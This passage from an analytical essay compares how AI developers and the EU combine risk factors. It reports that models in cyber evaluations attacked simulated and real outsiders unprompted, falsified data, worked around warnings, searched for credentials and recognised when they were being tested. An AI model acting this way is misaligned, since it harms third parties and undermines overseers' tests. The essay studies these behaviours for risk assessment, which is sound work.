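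The company describes its assessments as "holistic". It identifies the risks, analyses the model's capabilities and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. Having to record this decision helps because later events can show that it was wrong. But as with OpenAI, once a model passes the gate, the company makes an overall judgment without stating how it weights the factors.

Frontierrisk, a newsletter on AI risk, welcomed the new levels and tougher security standard in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but found the new section on governance thin and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The lack of an aggregation rule makes this problem more serious, because an outsider with the test results could check whether a company had applied a formula correctly but would find a holistic judgment much harder to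 check.

The same update merged two risk domains, misalignment and AI research. Under a gate, this makes no difference as long as the thresholds stay the same, since a model that crosses one of them still triggers a review. Under an average of five equally weighted domains, the merger would cut the two domains' combined share of the total from 40% to 25%. A less obvious advantage of gates is therefore that the result doesn't depend on how finely the list of risks is divided.

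### The EU's presumption and Annex XIII

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 gives two ways for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk.

The first is to have "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). This presumption is a gate on a single factor, so it treats a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations differently from one trained with 0.9 × 10^25, though the two may not differ in practice.

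Passing the threshold, however, mostly shifts the burden of proof to the company, which can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission may accept or reject the argument.

The second way covers models that the presumption misses. The Commission can designate a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the first group, taking into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

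- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU's internal market
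- the number of registered end-users

Annex XIII does not assign weights to its seven criteria. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, calls for an overall assessment of them. The annex contains a second presumption, that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption settles only the criterion about reach, which the Commission still has to weigh against the other six.

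The first three criteria overlap heavily. For most language models, a good approximation is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training data

with the data measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can work out the third. If the Commission gave all seven criteria equal weight, the sheer size of the training run would account for three-sevenths of the total. Walt's list allows the same repeated counting with a new tank division.

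The annex's criteria also leave out propensity, so two models with the same size, abilities and users would look alike even if one regularly deceived people. This omission is defensible for a first screening, since companies can measure computation long before they know how a model behaves, but it means the criteria aren't enough to judge overall risk.

Suppose the Commission is considering two models below the compute threshold. One is a protein-design model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, with 300 business users. The other is a chatbot trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, with 50,000 business users and no unusual abilities. The Commission could designate both, either or neither without contradicting the annex, but each decision would limit its later ones. If it designated the chatbot and later spared a model that scored at least as high on every criterion, the chatbot's maker would have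 good reason to complain, since no set of positive weights could justify both decisions.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and a company can ask it to reassess a designation after six months.

### The Code of Practice

Once a model is in the class, its provider has to assess and reduce the risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security comes closer than Annex XIII to a full list of risk factors. It sorts the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third group, affordances and other sources, which largely overlaps with exposure. The propensities include a tendency to collude with other AI systems, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "lawlessness". The affordances include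 access to tools and how a company releases the model.

Companies that sign the chapter must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can use words such as "moderate", a grid that combines ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or percentages and amounts in euros. The chapter gives no weights for the sources of risk, and words and grids only rank risks without measuring how much they differ.

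The company then compares the risk with tiers it has defined itself. It has to define the tiers by capabilities, and may add propensities or other measures. It has to consider propensities when it analyses the risks, but one company could leave them out of its tiers while another made them decisive, and both could comply with the Code.

At least one tier must be higher than anything the model has reached, so the company has to describe in advance a result that would count as worse, which Walt never had to do. The company must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The company makes the first judgment itself and reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

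OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet these requirements. It has tiers for the Code's four risks and a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In its May announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. But the *Preparedness Framework* leaves out persuasion, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for harmful manipulation. A model that became much better at manipulating people could therefore move up a tier in that framework without reaching any threshold in the other.

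### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic used to rely more on gates. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 set capability levels and the precautions each would require. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which includes a roadmap for its safety work and regular Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps both. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company wouldn't follow in practice. It also said the value of the change would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

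A Risk Report argues in prose for an overall level of risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 considers sabotage risk, the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and excludes cases in which people deliberately use the model to do harm. Over more than 50 pages, which also cover how Anthropic monitors the model and protects it from theft, the report argues that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

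An earlier pilot report, on Claude Opus 4, shows how such an argument can combine the factors. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. It found these points reassuring but insufficient, so it also considered what would stop the model on each of the most likely routes to a catastrophe. In effect, propensity and capability set a starting level of risk, and exposure and safeguards then adjusted it for each route.

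Prose can express interactions between risk factors that a weighted sum can't. For example, greater skill at hiding sabotage matters a great deal in a model that has shown signs of a tendency towards it, but hardly at all in a model with no such tendency. However, a reader can't change an input to a prose argument and see what happens to the conclusion. If Anthropic's monitors caught 80% of sabotage attempts rather than 95%, four times as many would get through, but a reader couldn't tell whether the risk would still be rated "very low". Assessors who use the HCR-20 checklist for violence also decide their final rating by judgment, but they first score every patient on the same twenty factors.

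Anthropic writes its Risk Reports itself, with some outside scrutiny. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, has been able to request an external review of a report since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy.

OpenAI is also moving towards prose arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured argument like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI says it is working on a framework for safety cases but can't yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields.

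### How Claude Opus 5 came to be "very low"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a safety document, the *System Card* (2026). In its summary, Anthropic judges the model's alignment risk mainly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic also considered Opus 5's covert capabilities, meaning what it could do without anyone noticing.

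This avoids weights if Opus 5 is no higher than Fable 5 on any factor, which is called dominance. But "not more capable overall" is a weaker claim. A model can be less capable overall and still be better at one dangerous task, and judging capability "overall" already requires combining capabilities. Exposure can also differ, because a slightly weaker but much cheaper model may do far more work and have access to far more people's files.

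The EU's Code has a more demanding version of this comparison, which is close to a test for dominance. It relaxes some requirements for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. Broadly, to qualify, the model must score no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known difference in its capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk.

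A company that compares each new model only with the last one can miss a gradual rise in risk. If each model were 10% riskier than the one before, and the company considered 10% too little to worry about, the risk would be 61% higher after five new models. The company would see the full increase only if it compared the latest model with the first or with a fixed standard.

Anthropic did make one such comparison, concluding that Opus 5's risk was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", a powerful model it introduced in the spring of 2026 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 5*). A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 had called that model's alignment risk very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Opus 4.6 came out before Mythos Preview, so if "sabotage risk" and "alignment risk" mean roughly the same thing, Anthropic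 thought the risk had risen between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, though it labelled both "very low".

The comparison is still useful because it shows the direction of the change, though not its size. If "very low" covered any chance of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000, the risk could rise fiftyfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, without changing the label, while a much smaller rise, from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 900, would change it. Anthropic's summary doesn't give a probability for the label or weights for the factors behind it.

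The capability side of the verdict also depends on how hard the testers try. Opus 5 failed some research experiments, in one case by sitting idle for eight hours. Mowshowitz argued that these failures are weak evidence of what the model can do, because a sensible user would notice and give it better instructions. If he is right, Anthropic's capability findings were somewhat too low. That alone wouldn't show that the verdict was wrong, because the verdict also depended on alignment, and the findings on Fable 5 may have been too low for the same reason.

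Anthropic reportedly rated misalignment risk "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September. This is a step up from "very low" only if "alignment risk" and "misalignment risk" cover the same harms over the same period, and if Anthropic uses its labels consistently. Even then, readers couldn't tell from the labels what had changed. The newer model might be better at hiding what it does, it might misbehave more often, or Anthropic might be less sure that its tests would reveal misbehaviour. These problems call for different remedies, so a company that changes its rating should say which factor changed and how much of the difference it explains.

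None of these developers or regulators requires a numerical estimate of overall risk, although the Code allows companies to give one.

| Document | Factors | Who decides | What would change the verdict | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Three categories of capability, then safeguards and baseline risk | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Reaching High or Critical; evidence that safeguards are too weak | Gate, then unweighted list with overall judgment |
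| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Capability levels, then precautions | Google DeepMind | Reaching a level; an inadequate case for safety | Gate, then unweighted list with overall judgment |
| AI Act, Article 51 presumption | Training computation | Set by law; the Commission hears objections | Passing 10^25 operations; a successful objection | Gate |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Seven criteria covering size, capability and reach | European Commission | A finding that the model is equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities | Unweighted list with overall judgment |
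| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Capabilities, propensities, affordances | The provider, which reports to the AI Office | Reaching a tier at which the provider judges the risk unacceptable | Unweighted list with overall judgment, then gate; numbers optional |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Risk Reports | Capabilities, alignment, safeguards | Anthropic, with some external review | Failure of a main step in the argument | Unweighted list with overall judgment |

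## Which ways of combining AI risk factors avoid the problem?

A developer can avoid Walt's problem only by stating its rule for combining risk factors, and that rule has to suit the way the factors lead to harm. Of Walt's four sources of threat, aggregate power is closest to a model's general capability and the computing power behind it, while offensive capability is closest to specific dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into networks. Exposure replaces proximity, and propensity replaces aggressive intentions.

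Nobody seems to have applied Walt's four sources of threat to AI systems before. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a related idea, the balance between attack and defence, to examine how far AI helps people to cause harm or to prevent it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how rival governments might react if the United States were about to acquire AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. In that paper, the threat is still a state, and AI adds to its power.

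### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that testers can sample a model's propensity by putting it in the same situation five hundred times, then changing one sentence of its instructions and doing it again. No foreign ministry could rerun the summer of 1914 to count how often Germany attacked.

However, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

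Unlike proximity, exposure is something people can change. Finland can't move away from Russia, but a developer can remove a model's tools or limit who may use it. Testers can also increase exposure. In a 2026 cyber evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents live internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks. Some of the agents then acted against real people and organisations outside the test. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these unsanctioned actions. A risk assessment of a model therefore means little unless the assessors state what exposure they assumed.

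It is also less clear whose intentions matter. OpenAI distinguishes harm a model causes by acting without permission from harm it causes by helping a user who wants to do harm. In the second case, the hostile intentions are the user's, and the relevant propensity is how readily the model helps.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later.

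Astra was also more inclined to cause harm than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in one test but not in the others. Before Astra's release, AISI gave both models difficult cyber tasks in a simulation, again with the classifiers off. Astra took unrequested harmful action against simulated outsiders in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In the table's other results, all from OpenAI's system card, Sol was more inclined to cause harm than Astra.

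| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action outside the task, in simulated cyber work | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacking an off-limits target planted near a very hard cyber task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working around a warning in office tasks | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
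| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

These results come from different situations, so they don't contradict one another. In AISI's simulation, internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. The wording of the task also made a large difference. OpenAI's system card gives an earlier count from AISI, in which Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

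Test awareness could bias AISI's and OpenAI's results in opposite directions. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. In OpenAI's tests, a model that suspected it was being tested might have behaved better than usual. OpenAI partly addressed this by comparing the two models on 54,218 internal coding tasks. In the cases where neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

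If AISI's result is the right measure of propensity, Astra is higher than Sol on both capability and propensity. At equal exposure, Astra is then riskier by dominance, whatever the weights. If OpenAI's planted target is the right measure, Astra is higher on capability but lower on propensity, and the ranking depends on the aggregation rule. People who disagree about Astra may therefore disagree about which test is right before they consider weights.

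### What a gate, a sum and a product conclude

A gate on capability uses none of the numbers in the table above. Astra passes the Critical threshold, so it needs the strongest safeguards whether it misbehaves in 29% of runs or in none. Someone still has to set the gate's cut-off by deciding how many hardened systems count as "many". The security company Irregular found large gains in its own tests, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest class, "Elite".

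Later evidence supports OpenAI's rating. In December 2026 AISI reported that Astra took control of a hardened simulated company network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons for caution, including that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no security team was defending the network.

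A developer could add a gate on propensity, such as a limit of 5% on unrequested attacks. Both models would fail it in AISI's main result, but Astra would pass easily when given the clearer instructions. So this gate needs fixed test conditions as well as a cut-off.

A weighted sum and a product both need a score for every factor. Suppose Astra scores 0.9 on cyber capability, Sol scores 0.6, and both score 0.5 on exposure. These scores are invented, but the propensity scores come from the tests.

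| Source of propensity score | Rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation | Equal-weight average | 0.39 | 0.56 | Astra |
| AISI's simulation | Product | 0.02 | 0.13 | Astra |
| OpenAI's planted target | Equal-weight average | 0.55 | 0.47 | Sol |
| OpenAI's planted target | Product | 0.17 | 0 | Sol |

The ranking reverses when the test changes but not when a product replaces the average. Different weights could still change the ranking in the third row. Astra leads by 0.3 on capability and Sol leads by 0.554 on propensity, so Astra would come first if capability counted at least 1.85 times as much as propensity.

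The two rules differ much more when access is restricted. Suppose OpenAI locked Astra away completely, so that its exposure fell to zero. With AISI's figures, Astra's average would fall from 0.56 to 0.40, still above Sol's 0.39, so averaging would rank a model that nobody could use, and that could reach nothing, as riskier than one in general use. The product would fall to zero, which is more sensible. Under the product rule, Astra becomes the safer of the two once its exposure is less than about a seventh of Sol's. Judging whether OpenAI's restrictions are enough would require knowing how far they cut exposure.

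Multiplying the factors creates its own problem when one of them is measured as zero. Astra never attacked the planted target, so its product is zero, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. A model that attacks in 1% of cases would still get through 300 trials without attacking about 5% of the time. OpenAI warns that the result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world use. An analyst who multiplies the factors should therefore replace an observed zero with a small upper limit on the true rate.

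These scores only rank the two models, so an analyst needs counts to estimate how much harm to expect. Suppose customers set Astra 100,000 tasks a year like those in AISI's simulation, and the safeguards miss one attack in a hundred. At Astra's rate of 29.2%, about 292 attacks would get through, compared with 63 for Sol. If clearer instructions brought Astra's rate down to 0.4%, the number would be 4. The simulated rate applies only to tasks like AISI's, so the analyst would have to find out how common those tasks are.

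A single propensity score also mixes OpenAI's two pathways, and averaging them would hide that Sol did worse on one and Astra on the other. OpenAI reports that in tests of whether users could talk the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so Sol gave in nearly five times as often. This comparison may favor Astra, since OpenAI says it designed some of its jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked without being asked nearly five times as often as Sol.

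A better rule multiplies the factors along each pathway and then adds the pathways:

expected harm = (harmful requests × chance the model helps × chance other safeguards fail × harm per case) + (ordinary tasks × chance of an unrequested attack × chance safeguards fail × harm per case)

Capability affects the total mostly through the harm per case, since a more capable model's attacks succeed more often and do more damage. It makes sense to multiply the factors within a pathway, because a zero in any of them prevents harm through that pathway, and to add the two pathways together, because closing one leaves the other open. This structure requires no weights, but it requires eight numbers, some of which will be little better than guesses.

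### A model that states its rule

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated such numbers for the first pathway in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general approach. Murray, who works at the nonprofit SaferAI, and his colleagues object to capability gates because a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it.

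They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one,

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by only 20%, the loss would slightly more than double, because 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.07.

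The chance of success is itself a product. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step. Each step's probability is conditional on success at the previous one. In an attack with six steps, raising the chance at each from 60% to 70% raises the overall chance from 4.7% to 11.8%. Where any of several methods would complete a step, they used the chance that at least one works, which for two independent methods with chances *a* and *b* is *a* + *b* − *ab*.

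Murray and colleagues first used past cases, published statistics and expert review to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular problem from one of two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine of the 43 experts they approached answered this for ransomware attacks on small firms. These experts gave a range for each value, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts.

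A computer then combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation, which is repeated random sampling. In each round, it picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Using one expert per round keeps related estimates together, since someone who expects AI to attract more attackers may also expect it to make them more successful. Repeating the process produced a spread of possible losses for each scenario.

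In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the best AI of 2025 seemed to lower the loss, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out some of the largest possible losses.

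Because the rule multiplies the risk factors, Murray and colleagues could also use logarithms to divide an increase among its causes. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled their chance of success, the loss would rise sixfold. The extra attackers would account for log 2 ÷ log 6, or 39%, of the increase, and the higher success rate for the other 61%. In the nine scenarios, no single factor was consistently the main cause. A company whose risk label moves from "very low" to "low" could report a similar breakdown if it had a stated rule for combining risk factors.

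### Is the precision false?

A dollar figure can look far more exact than the guesses behind it. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the one scenario with both human and simulated experts, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. One human expert, who seems to have overlooked the baseline, gave a value for a world with AI that was only a third of it.

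Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are very uncertain, but argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. They add that nuclear power and aviation also moved from verbal to numerical assessments. Calling the risk "moderate" would have made the guesses harder to find without removing them. Their argument is a good defence of publishing the numbers but not of acting on them, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

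A less obvious weakness is that the ranges cover uncertainty about the inputs but not about the form of the rule. A real attacker may partly succeed at one step and carry on, but the model does not allow for this. It also leaves out defenders who respond with better protection, and it assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities.

That last assumption matters most for a company deciding whether to release a model, because restricting access is one of its main options. Murray and colleagues note that they could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets around the safeguards. If that chance were 10%, the increase in loss due to AI would fall by roughly 90%. They left it out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards of leading models. For Astra, this factor and the whole second pathway would be the most important additions.

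### Five practices and their costs

The easiest improvement is to publish the factor profile, meaning separate results for capability, propensity, exposure and safeguards. Readers who disagree with the company's rule can then apply their own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) partly does this for Astra, reporting that cyber capability rose, alignment improved, and monitorability (how easily overseers can detect misbehaviour) fell. A full profile would also state the conditions of each test, since Astra's rate in one version of AISI's simulation fell from 12% to 0.4% with clearer instructions. Detailed results could help attackers, so a company might publish ranges for the most sensitive capabilities.

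Checking for dominance takes minutes once the profiles exist, but one model dominates another less often as the profiles get longer. With ten unrelated measures, one of two models would be ahead on all ten only about once in 512 comparisons. Astra received fewer flags than Sol for most kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's simulated coding work, but more for searching for credentials such as passwords. Someone has to decide beforehand whether an exception like that is serious enough to rule out dominance.

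Trying several rules also takes little extra work once the scores exist. If an average, a product and a gate all lead to the same decision, there is no need to argue about weights. If they lead to different decisions, the company learns which assumption it has to defend. However, it might run six rules and report only the most convenient result. It also needs a policy for handling conflicting results. Always following the strictest one would be safe, but the rule most prone to overstating risk could then override all the others.

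Fixing the rule before the results come in deals with that temptation. Anyone who chose a measure of propensity after seeing the Astra results could have defended either ranking. A company should also fix the tests in advance, including how much computing they may use, because AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changes the capability it measures.

A fixed rule may miss a danger nobody expected, and developers may train models to pass known tests. OpenAI avoided the second problem in some of its tests by building them after Astra's training had finished. A company can also let itself override the rule, as long as it publishes the rule's result next to its own verdict. After enough cases, outsiders could see whether the overrides had made the company's verdicts more accurate. This would be worth checking because formulas often match or beat experts in other fields.

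Scoring past verdicts against incidents is the slowest and most expensive of the five, but it is the only one that can show whether a rule predicts harm. It works only if the verdicts are definite. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the company network that Astra later broke into, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The prediction was definite enough for everyone to see that it was wrong. But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error had given the models more access than AISI intended. AISI therefore can't tell how wrong the prediction would have been under the planned conditions.

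A probability is easier to score than a rating such as "very low", because the Brier score requires a number. It squares the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an incident as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if no incident happens and 0.9025 if one does.

Serious incidents are rare, so the scores take a long time to become informative. If a company gave each of 20 models a 5% chance of an incident, there would be a 36% chance of seeing none if the forecasts were right, and a 12% chance if the true risk were twice as high. Public records also need sorting. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, covers the model's release although nobody had yet reported harm from it. Few incident reports include the number of similar runs that passed without trouble,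 although AISI reported a total of 122 runs by seven models for its own incident.

Good safeguards, like alliances, can also prevent the harm that would have shown the danger was real. If a company rates a model as high-risk, restricts it and sees no harm, the rating may have been right or too cautious. Unlike a government, the company can partly check by rerunning events. OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that the ones it used in production would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A company can learn even faster by forecasting smaller, more frequent events, such as how many unauthorised actions its monitors will stop in a model's first month.
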